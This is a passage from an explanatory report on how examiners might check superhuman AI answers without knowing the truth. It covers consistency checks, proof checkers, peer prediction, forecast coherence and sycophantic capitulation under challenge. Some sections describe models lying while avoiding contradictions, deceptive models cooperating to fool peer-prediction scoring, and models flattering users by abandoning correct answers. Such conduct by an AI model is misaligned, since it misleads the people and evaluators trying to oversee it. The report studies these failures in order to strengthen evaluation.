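| Able model that lies no better | 0.1% | 30% | 75% |
| Able model that also lies much better | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |

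In the second row, honest mistakes have almost disappeared, so most of the remaining contradictions come from lies. But a model that reasons better can also be better at working out what would follow if its lie were true, which helps it avoid contradicting itself, and in the third row a contradiction is again weak evidence of lying. The argument therefore depends on whether models' accuracy improves faster than their skill at lying, which nobody has measured for superhuman models.

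In the cross-examinations by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 94% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's deliberate falsehoods, but also about 45% of its honest answers, counting both correct and incorrect ones. A rejection therefore only about doubled the odds that Sonnet was lying.

An examiner of an AI scientist would also face the limits that Fluri and colleagues found in their method. One is that violations can be rare. If one set of related questions in 10,000 leads to a violation, an examiner must try about 30,000 sets for a 95% chance of seeing one. A computer can test that many sets of chess positions. An astronomer who has to confirm that the questions in each set about a torn star are properly related might manage a hundred sets, which would leave a 99% chance of finding nothing. The genetic algorithm helped find violations in chess because a program could measure the gap between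 any two answers, but measuring the gap between two explanations in prose requires judgment.

Like the model that always outputs "doubles", an engine that evaluated every position as a draw would pass all four chess checks. Fluri and colleagues accept this and write that passing "should never be interpreted as a safety guarantee".

Finally, some forecasts change what they predict. Suppose savers read a model's forecast of the chance that their bank will fail. If the forecast is 5%, they leave their money there and 5% is right, but if it is 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and 90% is right. If two copies of the model gave these different answers, a consistency check would report a violation, even though either answer would be correct once published. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't allow for several correct answers. An AI scientist could create the same problem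 if its forecasts were used to decide which experiments received funding.

### What machine-checked proofs have changed

For much of mathematics, nobody needs to rely on consistency alone any more, because AI systems can now write very long proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and a separate program checks every step. This check works whether or not a person could have found the proof or can follow it.

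Marro, Yu and colleagues were more doubtful about proof checkers in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (February 2026). They argued that proof checkers need extensive human guidance for difficult results, and that people who can't read an AI's long formal proof must trust the AI that wrote it. Progress since then has made the first point out of date. The second seems mistaken, because people have to trust the checking program, not the AI that wrote the proof.

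Another of their objections still holds. A checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may not mean what its readers think. If someone's definition of prime numbers accidentally includes 1, a valid proof about "primes" may be about something else. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, although these are usually much shorter than the proof. Consistency checks can help, for instance by testing whether the definition gives the expected result for familiar numbers.

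Empirical science benefits much less, because neither a proof checker nor an interactive proof can test a theory's assumptions about real stars. The observations that could test them may take years or be expensive. Until those observations are made, examiners need another way to decide which explanations deserve attention.

### Answers that survive criticism

Marro and colleagues propose critique-resilient benchmarking, in which an answer counts as correct until a critic proves a specific error in it. A reader who cannot check a 50-page proof may still be able to check that a counterexample refutes one step. The judge's task is easier than in the cross-examinations in *LM vs LM*, because the judge rules on one alleged error rather than the whole answer.

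They tried it with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Each model wrote a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, 352 in all, and answered its own questions. If another model proved that a question was flawed or that its author's answer was wrong, the question was dropped. The other models then answered the remaining questions, and each question's author could accept an answer or allege an error. The two sides debated the allegation for up to five turns each, and the models not involved voted on it. People decided the cases on which the models disagreed.

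An answer that survived counted as a win for the model that gave it. Marro and colleagues turned wins into ratings with the formula

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ)),

where β is the strength of the answering model, α is how difficult the author's questions usually are, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's usual ones. If strength and difficulty are equal, the answer has a 50% chance of surviving. If strength is greater by 2, the chance is about 88%.

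The ratings agreed fairly well with scores on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85. This was an easy test, since almost any sensible measure would rank GPT-3.5 below GPT-5.2. Ratings from one part of the data also predicted 92% of the results in the rest, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common result.

Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with models as weak as GPT-3.5, and the rankings hardly changed. They think this suggests that people could judge disputes between models much stronger than themselves. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because few disputes were close. When the voting models were unanimous, they upheld 566 allegations and rejected 10, so a judge that upheld every allegation would have agreed with them in 98% of these cases.

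An answer may also survive only because the critics missed its error. To look for such cases, Marro and colleagues checked pairs of surviving answers to the same question for consistency. GPT-5.4 judged that 160 of 3,779 pairs, about 4%, contradicted each other. Among pairs from the strongest models, at most 0.4% were contradictory. Those models may have been nearly always right, but the rate could also be this low if they shared some of their mistakes.

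The method relies on a critic being able to point to an error, so it may miss the kind of false assumption that Sedoc, Zhang and Foster blamed for their examiners' weaker results in physics. Marro and colleagues tested only mathematics, where machine-checked proofs are most useful.

### Models that predict one another

Peer prediction instead scores an answer by how well it helps predict other models' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted the method from research on how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check.

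In a talk about the method, Qiu and colleagues explain the idea with a geometry problem that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Most people answer 3, the ratio of the two radii. The correct answer is 4, because the centre of the small circle travels around a circle of radius 4. Even the people who set this problem for the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam, got it wrong. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can often guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. A person who can't solve the problem can therefore look for the expert by asking everyone to predict the others' answers.

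In the version for language models, a third model, called the expert, makes the predictions. It estimates how likely model B's answer is, reads model A's answer, and estimates again. A's score is

log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

If reading A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 1% to 4%, A scores log 4 ≈ 1.4. If it lowers the estimate to 0.5%, A scores about −0.7. The expert doesn't have to decide whether either answer is true.

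Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Rewarding it with peer-prediction scores from an expert model about 60 times smaller then restored most of the lost accuracy. Rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly worked less well.

They also found that a weak expert can be better than a strong one at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. A strong expert can often work out the answer without help, so A's answer adds little. A weak expert has to rely on A's answer, so it makes a larger difference whether that answer is honest or misleading.

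The results are less encouraging for finding correct answers. Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds of score with whether each answer was right. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and a negative number means wrong answers tended to score higher.

| Parameters of the scoring model | Peer prediction | Consistency | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
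| 500 million | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than consistency with the small experts and worse with the large ones, but all these correlations are low. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That can't fully explain it, because if half the answers were right and bell-shaped scores separated them perfectly from the wrong ones, the correlation would still be about 0.8. Correlations were higher for averages over whole subjects, at 0.75 in physics and 0.82 in biology, but close to zero in the humanities. Such averages would be of little help to an astronomer judging a single answer about one star.

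Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by trying several on questions with known answers. The choice matters because the wrong expert favours wrong answers. But results on these questions, like the pass rates of consistency checks, may not carry over to research questions.

The method also depends on whether the other models are honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is a model's best strategy as long as the others are honest too. But when two or three of four models were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A much smaller expert did better, but the researchers have no general protection against models that cooperate to deceive. Honest models can also share a mistake. If every model sincerely believed that the small circle turns three times, their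 answers would still predict one another very well.

Qiu and colleagues raise a further difficulty with superhuman models in their talk. If a model knows something unrelated to what the expert or any other model knows, reporting it doesn't help to predict their answers, so the model has no incentive to report it. For example, if only one model had worked out where the torn star's light comes from, peer prediction might not reward it for saying so. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a large and varied group of models, so that none can be sure it is the only one that knows, but they aren't satisfied with this solution.

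## Forecasts that must obey the laws of probability

Forecasting is the easiest place to test whether consistent models are also accurate. An examiner can check a model's forecasts for consistency as soon as it makes them, before anyone knows the outcomes. Once the outcomes are known, the examiner can see whether the more consistent models were also more accurate.

### Scoring forecasts and betting against them

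The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but simple accuracy does not. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares two forecasters of an event whose true chance is 60%. One forecasts 60% and the other 100%. Both think the event will probably happen, so they are right equally often, but the first has a better expected Brier score, 0.24 compared with 0.40. Another common measure is calibration, or whether events forecast at 30%, for example, happen 30% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that on rare events, a forecaster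 can be better calibrated than more useful ones by always giving the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. If it bet according to those probabilities, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats win, and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the Republicans. Someone who sold it both tickets would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

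Forecasts are coherent if they agree with some probability distribution, a way of dividing 100% among all possible outcomes. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a search for the most profitable Dutch book therefore covers every consistency check that the laws of probability allow on a given set of forecasts. If the search finds nothing, no further test of the same forecasts can show that they are incoherent. But the theorem only guarantees that some distribution fits the forecasts, and that distribution may be absurd.

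### Ten checks and one unit of measurement

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used this idea to compare consistency with accuracy. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and wrote 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions were settled between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. They used GPT-4o to turn these questions into groups of related ones. Models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-mini then answered each question separately.

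In the 2023 experiment with GPT-4's forecasts, Fluri and colleagues used a different scale for each check. Paleka and colleagues measure every violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting it, which they call the arbitrage metric. A bookmaker who never changed the prices could lose an unlimited amount, so they assume a bookmaker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns log p₁ − log p₀ if the event happens, and log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₀) if it doesn't.

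For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the largest guaranteed profit is

V(p, q) = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If p and q add up to 1, the two square roots are p and 1 − p, so the logarithm is zero and the trader makes no profit. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, the square roots are about 0.447 and 0.548, and V is about 0.01. The trader earns this profit by moving the two forecasts to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first question and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second.

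Since a model's forecasts vary a little from run to run, Paleka and colleagues count a violation only if the score V is at least 0.01. The same gap scores higher when forecasts are near certainty. Forecasts of 89% for an event and 1% for its opposite total ten points less than 100%, but they score about 0.057 because the first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen, eleven times the second forecast. At the 0.01 threshold, o1-mini, an early reasoning model, was inconsistent about an event and its opposite more than half the time.

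The table gives the correlation between forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass.

| Check | What must hold | Forecasting sites | News questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
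| Paraphrase | Rewording A does not change its probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| And | "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| Or | "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
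| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |

Consistency on the conditional check correlated closely with accuracy on both sets of questions, but consistency on the negation check did so only on the questions from forecasting sites. On the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent about negation were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

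These correlations are rough because each used at most 14 forecasters, and some of those were the same model with different instructions. Even if there were no real relationship, 14 independent forecasters would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.36 about one time in five. For the conditional check, where the correlation was 0.71, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

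Still, the last column shows a pattern. A forecaster that knows nothing and always says 50% passes seven of the ten checks. The three it fails have the highest correlations on the news questions, and two of them have the highest on the site questions. This fits the Bayesian argument at the start of the report that a check is worth more if fewer models without understanding pass it. The conditional check is also the closest of the ten to a what-if question, since the forecaster must estimate how likely B would be if A happened.

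But even this check is not very demanding. A forecaster that always answers 50% has a violation of 0.069 on it, close to GPT-4o-mini's average of 0.062 on the news questions, although GPT-4o-mini had a far better Brier score (0.185, compared with 0.25 for the constant forecaster).

### Better at forecasting or better at everything

A stronger model may know more about the world and also make fewer logical errors, so consistency and accuracy could rise together even if neither directly affected the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. For comparison, they correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on the college questions in the MMLU exam collection. The correlation was 0.55 for the site questions and 0.38 for the news questions.

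On the site questions, the negation and paraphrase checks predicted accuracy hardly better than an exam unrelated to the future. The conditional check did much better than the exam on both sets, so it probably measures something more than general ability. A stricter test would compare forecasters with equal exam scores, but that would require many more than 14 forecasters.

The correlations also compare whole forecasters. They could help an examiner choose between two models, but they do not show that a model's most consistent forecasts are its most accurate.

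Some evidence suggests that training a model to be accurate can also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model on about 50,000 questions drawn from the news, rewarding it for correct answers and honest probabilities. Its long-term forecasts also became more consistent, although the training didn't reward consistency. An examiner who can see only consistency needs to know whether the reverse is true, so that greater consistency also brings greater accuracy.

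### Making a forecaster more consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested this with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects an ordinary model's forecasts.

1. It takes a question, such as whether a bill will pass, and writes the opposite question.
2. It asks GPT-4o-mini both questions separately. Suppose the answers are 50% and 60%.
3. It calculates the consistent forecasts that the imaginary trader would choose, about 45% and 55%.
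4. It gives 45% as its forecast for the original question.

The corrected forecasts can still be inconsistent. When asked the opposite question, the program writes the opposite of that, which may be worded differently from the original and so give it a different pair of answers to correct. Paleka and colleagues therefore repeated the correction up to four times, each time starting from the previous round's corrected forecaster. Correcting for all ten checks at that depth would have cost about $2,500 per question, so they tried only three of the checks. The table gives the results on the news questions after four rounds.

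| Checks used for correction | Negation violation | Paraphrase violation | Conditional violation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.173 |

Correcting the forecasts for negation nearly eliminated violations of the negation check, but doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. Testing only negation would have made the forecaster seem much improved.

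Of the ten checks, only the five that include a question about two or more things being true together got worse after the correction for negation, probably because GPT-4o-mini handled the opposites of such questions badly. Suppose it sensibly gives "both A and B" a 10% chance, but misreads the question about "not both" and gives that 60%. To make the two answers consistent, the program would then raise its forecast for "both A and B" from 10% to about 21%, turning a good forecast into a bad one.

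The other corrections were more encouraging. Correcting forecasts with the expected-evidence check reduced the average violation on all ten checks and slightly improved the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues had hoped for this because each such correction takes another relevant event into account. However, combining several forecasts can improve accuracy just by cancelling random errors. The researchers describe the runs as preliminary and conclude that correcting one check did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the other checks.

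The loss of accuracy seems to contradict a mathematical result. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a known proof that moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones improves their total Brier score whatever the outcome. For example, forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite become 45% and 55%. The total score then improves from 0.61 to 0.605 if the event happens, and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it doesn't.

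The guarantee covers the total score for both questions, but ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the forecast for the original question. If the event happens, that forecast's score worsens from 0.25 to about 0.30. The guaranteed improvement is also tiny, and it is not evidence of whether the event was likely.

### Betting against 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for the best possible Dutch book instead of choosing particular checks. They gave models a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges based on the stock's usual variation. The four ranges give 14 events, such as "the return falls in one of the two middle ranges", excluding the impossible and certain events. They asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 stock-date pairs.

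Their measure of incoherence is the profit that a trader can guarantee for each dollar staked. Writing pᵢ for the forecast of event i and bᵢ for the stake on it, with negative stakes for bets against the event, the measure is

max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The inner part finds the trader's worst outcome for any given set of bets, and the outer part chooses the bets that make this worst outcome as good as possible. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and exactly.

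In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return in the lower middle range, 0.3833 to one in the upper middle range, and 0.8167 to one in either, although the first two add up to only 0.7833. At prices set by these forecasts, a trader can buy a bet on each range that pays a third of a dollar, and sell a bet on the combination that pays the same amount. The two separate bets cost about 26.1 cents, and the combined one brings in about 27.2 cents. If the return falls in either range, the trader collects a third of a dollar and owes the same amount. Otherwise, neither side pays. The trader makes 1.1 cents whatever the return.

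The 15 models included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Guaranteed profits ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. That is nearly a hundredfold difference, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier score agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in coherence, but only 32 in accuracy.

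That is the best evidence so far that consistency can rank models, but the choice of subject may have strengthened the correlation. Nobody can predict much about a stock's return tomorrow, so a sensible forecaster mostly reports how often returns fall in each range. If returns followed a bell curve exactly, a forecaster that knew only the curve would be perfectly coherent and have an expected Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14 events, near the middle of the models' range. A model that strays from these frequencies at random becomes both less coherent and less accurate. The correlation may therefore be weaker in subjects where accuracy depends on knowing something that other forecasters don't.

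Some of the models may also have been trained on the outcomes, because their training data ended after the dates in the experiment. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a model that had memorised every outcome would be perfectly coherent as well as accurate.

### How the question affects coherence

Andrews and Sarkar then added notes to the instructions for GPT-OSS-120B that should make no difference, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning or had a phone battery at 70%. Most of the notes made the forecasts less coherent. A remark that the person felt optimistic and an admittedly uninformed guess of "around 70%" had the largest effects, increasing incoherence by as much as tenfold.

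The model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions, so randomness was not the main cause of the incoherence. Averaging its answers helped only a little.

Surprisingly, useful information could also reduce coherence. The model became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar told it how often returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when they instructed it to count these frequencies itself. Naming the company and adding a news headline about it also made the forecasts less coherent. A headline could improve a forecast but still make the set less coherent if the model used it for some of the 14 questions and ignored it for others.

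Questions that linked two stocks or several days exposed more incoherence. But when all 14 events appeared in a single question, the incoherence shrank to about the size of rounding errors. The model could evidently add up probabilities when they were presented together, but its answers from separate sessions were often inconsistent.

The difference helps explain the high scores in Prophet Arena, the forecasting benchmark that Yang and colleagues built. Their main evaluation covered 1,367 real events, about three-quarters of them in sports, that were settled before 11 October 2025. In one check, the probabilities of outcomes such as different teams winning the same championship had to add up to about 100%. The 21 models listed passed between 99.3% and 99.6% of the time. Another check required, for example, that a bitcoin price above $220,000 be no more likely than one above $200,000, and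 scores ranged from 90% to almost 100%.

Yang and colleagues regard these scores as a sign of mature logical reasoning. However, each model forecast all the outcomes of an event in a single answer and could see current betting-market prices, so it could pass by copying the prices and adjusting the total.

The scores were also a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score for outcomes that exclude one another, 99.6%, but the worst Brier score, 0.303. It would have been more accurate answering 50% every time. Grok-3-Mini had the lowest score on the bitcoin type of check, 90%, but its Brier score of 0.189 was close to the best model's 0.184. When nearly every model passes a check, the few failures are little help in deciding which model to trust.

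### Coherent forecasters that know nothing

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and every evening an examiner asks five forecasters for the chance of rain and the chance of no rain the next day.

| Forecaster | Do the two forecasts add up to 100%? | Brier score for rain |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| Always says 30% | yes | 0.21 |
| Is certain that it will never rain | yes | 0.30 |
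| Is certain that it will rain every day | yes | 0.70 |
| Says 90% for rain before wet days and 20% before dry days, but gives "no rain" 20% and 90% | no, 110% | 0.03 |

Only the last forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones, but it is also the one that fails the check. Saying 30% every day is even perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

More checks would catch a forecaster that says 50% to everything, because it fails the conditional check. But a forecaster that is certain of one false outcome would pass any number of them. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of one that is sure every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its forecasts are all 0% or 100% and follow from a single description of the world, so no Dutch book exists against them, and the only way to find the error is to compare them with the outcomes.

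Consistency checks can rank existing models without certifying any of them. Ranking works if less accurate models tend to contradict themselves more often, and in these experiments they usually did. Certifying a model would require checks that no ignorant forecaster could pass, and several kinds of ignorant forecaster can pass these. The link between inaccuracy and contradiction might also disappear if developers optimised models for the checks. In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, half the runs that trained a model for coherence ended in uninformative answers.

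Most of this evidence covers forecasts a few days or months ahead, but examiners would most want to rely on consistency when outcomes are years away. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that will be settled by the end of 2028. Examiners can already score models on these checks and, once the answers are known, can test whether the most consistent models were also the most accurate over several years.

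## Giving up correct answers when challenged

Cross-examination requires questioning a model's answers, but an objection can lead the model to change an answer without giving it a reason to. Suppose a model correctly says that doubling the absolute temperature of a gas in a sealed, rigid container doubles its pressure. The examiner replies, "I don't think so, are you sure?", and the model apologises and says that the pressure stays the same. This is capitulation, giving up an answer because the questioner objects, without new evidence or argument. The examiner may wrongly conclude from this contradiction that the model does not know the gas law.

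Giving in can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose an astronomer doubts a model's account of the torn star and says where she thinks the light comes from. The model agrees and fluently explains why it must come from there. The transcript reads as if the model had reached a better answer by reasoning, but the model may only have repeated her view and added a justification to fit it. If she is wrong, she has what looks like independent support for her mistake.

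A model that never changed its answers would avoid both problems, but it would also keep wrong answers after valid objections. If the container has a freely moving piston, the answer "doubles" is wrong, and a model that understands gases should withdraw it when the examiner points out the piston.

### Two flip rates

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early experiment on whether models give up correct answers when challenged. Ten models answered questions from seven tasks, and a simulated user then challenged each answer in one of five ways. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. They changed 27% of answers after a plain "Are you sure?" and 57% when the user added "I don't think so."

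These models are obsolete, but the results still show why a single flip rate is hard to interpret. GPT-4 flipped 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by about 6 points, because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones. However, an answer it kept when challenged was slightly more likely to be right than an unchallenged answer.

Take 100 answers, of which 70 are right. The table shows what remains after a challenge under different flip rates.

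| Right answers flipped | Wrong answers flipped | Answers that stand | Share of these that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70 right, 30 wrong | 70% |
| 20% | 20% | 56 right, 24 wrong | 70% |
| 10% | 60% | 63 right, 12 wrong | 84% |
| 40% | 10% | 42 right, 27 wrong | 61% |

If the model gives up 20% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones when challenged, the answers it keeps deserve no more trust than they did before. In the third row, the model gives up most of its wrong answers and few of its correct ones, so an answer it keeps deserves more trust. In the last row, an answer it keeps deserves less trust than it did before the challenge.

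The general rule follows from Bayes' rule. If r is the flip rate for right answers and w the flip rate for wrong ones, then

odds that a standing answer is right = original odds × (1 − r) / (1 − w).

In the third row, the original odds are 70 to 30 and the fraction is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. Multiplying them gives odds of 5.25 to 1, or 84%. For an answer the model gives up, the fraction is r/w instead. Only 7 of the 25 answers it gave up in that row were right.

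An examiner therefore has to measure how often a model flips right answers and how often it flips wrong ones. The total number of flips isn't enough, because a model that flipped 25% of both kinds would also abandon 25 answers, and the rest would still be only 70% right. A low flip rate isn't enough either. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, Google's PaLM 2 Bison flipped only about 10% of its answers, but it flipped right and wrong ones at nearly the same rate, so the odds that an answer was right rose by a factor of just 1.03 if the model kept it when challenged. GPT-3.5 Turbo flipped 60% of its answers, but it kept 45% of the right ones and only 20% of the wrong ones, so the odds rose by a factor of about 2.2. These ratios are rough because they come from averages over different tasks and wordings.

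### Objections that reveal an answer

An objection may also suggest a different answer to the model. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found this problem in SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. On SycEval's mathematics questions, models yielded slightly more often when the objection came before their answer (62%) than when it came afterwards (57%). But an objection that comes first has to name an answer, since there is nothing yet to object to. The later objections did not name one at SycEval's two weakest levels of pressure.

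Gupta and colleagues added the missing case, an objection that comes after the answer and names an alternative. Qwen2.5-3B gave up 18.5% of its right answers after a bare objection and 43.5% when the objection named a wrong answer. On questions it had got wrong, it reached the right answer in 12% of cases after a bare objection and in 78% when the objection supplied that answer. An examiner who saw only the 78% might think the model was good at correcting itself.

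When both kinds of objection named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five comparisons, with models yielding less when the objection came first. So timing probably did not cause the difference SycEval reported, or at least not alone.

The second confound was the position of instructions such as "reply with only the letter of your answer", which are used to make automatic grading easier. Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction from the objection to the original question, using 36 questions that two small models had answered correctly. One model gave up its correct answers 19 percentage points more often, and the other 8 points less often. The wording of the two instructions differed slightly, but in a later test with identical wording, moving the instruction still made Llama-3.1-8B give up correct answers less often and had no effect on Qwen3-4B. A benchmark that always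 puts the instruction in the same place could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

Larger models also react differently to the two kinds of objection. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral scenarios and measured changes of verdict rather than errors. Compared with when the user simply asked again, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion with fair confidence, and 5 points more often when the user only expressed doubt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, the ranking for stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking for expressed doubt, so a model that resists one kind of pressure may still give in to the other.

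A panel of examiners can put pressure on a model by agreeing with one another. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. On average, the models gave up 16% of their right answers when the peers were divided and 63% when all six backed the same wrong answer. Unanimous support for the right answer had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 33% to 52%. Qu and colleagues point out that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder, which may explain part of the difference. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost every time, giving up 95.5% of its right answers when they were wrong and accepting 98% of their corrections when they were right.

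### Bare challenges and room to reason

An examiner who challenges a model's answer without suggesting another still needs to know how the challenge itself affects the model's answer. Two studies from late 2026 seem to disagree about this.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the objection from the answer it proposes. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly, and then received different follow-up messages in separate copies of the conversation.

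| Follow-up message | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| States the right answer | 10 | 57 |

The bare challenge made the model give up 60% of its right answers and correct 15% of its wrong ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two models, which gave up 42% and 43% of their right answers and corrected 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Tran also tried to correct the 81 errors by asking again several times, starting a new chat and letting the model decline to answer. These methods corrected almost none of the errors, while supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them.

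In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models multiple-choice questions, then challenged their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a reply before giving a final answer. Lee varied the maximum length of this reply, measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model and questions | Longest reply | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
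|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU exam questions | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU exam questions | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science questions | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

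With more room, the models corrected far more of their errors and lost few additional right answers. Random switching can't explain this, because on four-option questions, replacing every wrong answer with a random alternative would correct about a third of them, and these models corrected more.

The two studies tested different conditions, so their results don't contradict each other. Tran asked for short answers and made no claim about what step-by-step reasoning could correct. When Lee also limited models to short replies, the Qwen models in the table corrected 12% to 22% of their errors, which is close to Tran's 15%.

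Reply length doesn't fully explain the difference, because even with short replies, Lee's Qwen models lost at most 13% of their right answers, compared with 60% in Tran's experiment. The type of question probably accounts for some of the gap. A model given four options can compare them again, but a trivia question requires it to recall a name, and more reasoning won't supply a fact it never learned. The models and the wording of the challenge also differed. Separating these causes would require repeating Tran's trivia experiment with long replies. Lee's results with longer replies seem the better guide for scientific explanations, which depend on reasoning as well as recall.

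Lee also gives a rule for when a challenge improves accuracy. Write a for the share of answers that are right at first, k for the share of right answers lost, and c for the share of wrong answers corrected. The change in accuracy is

(1 − a)c − ak,

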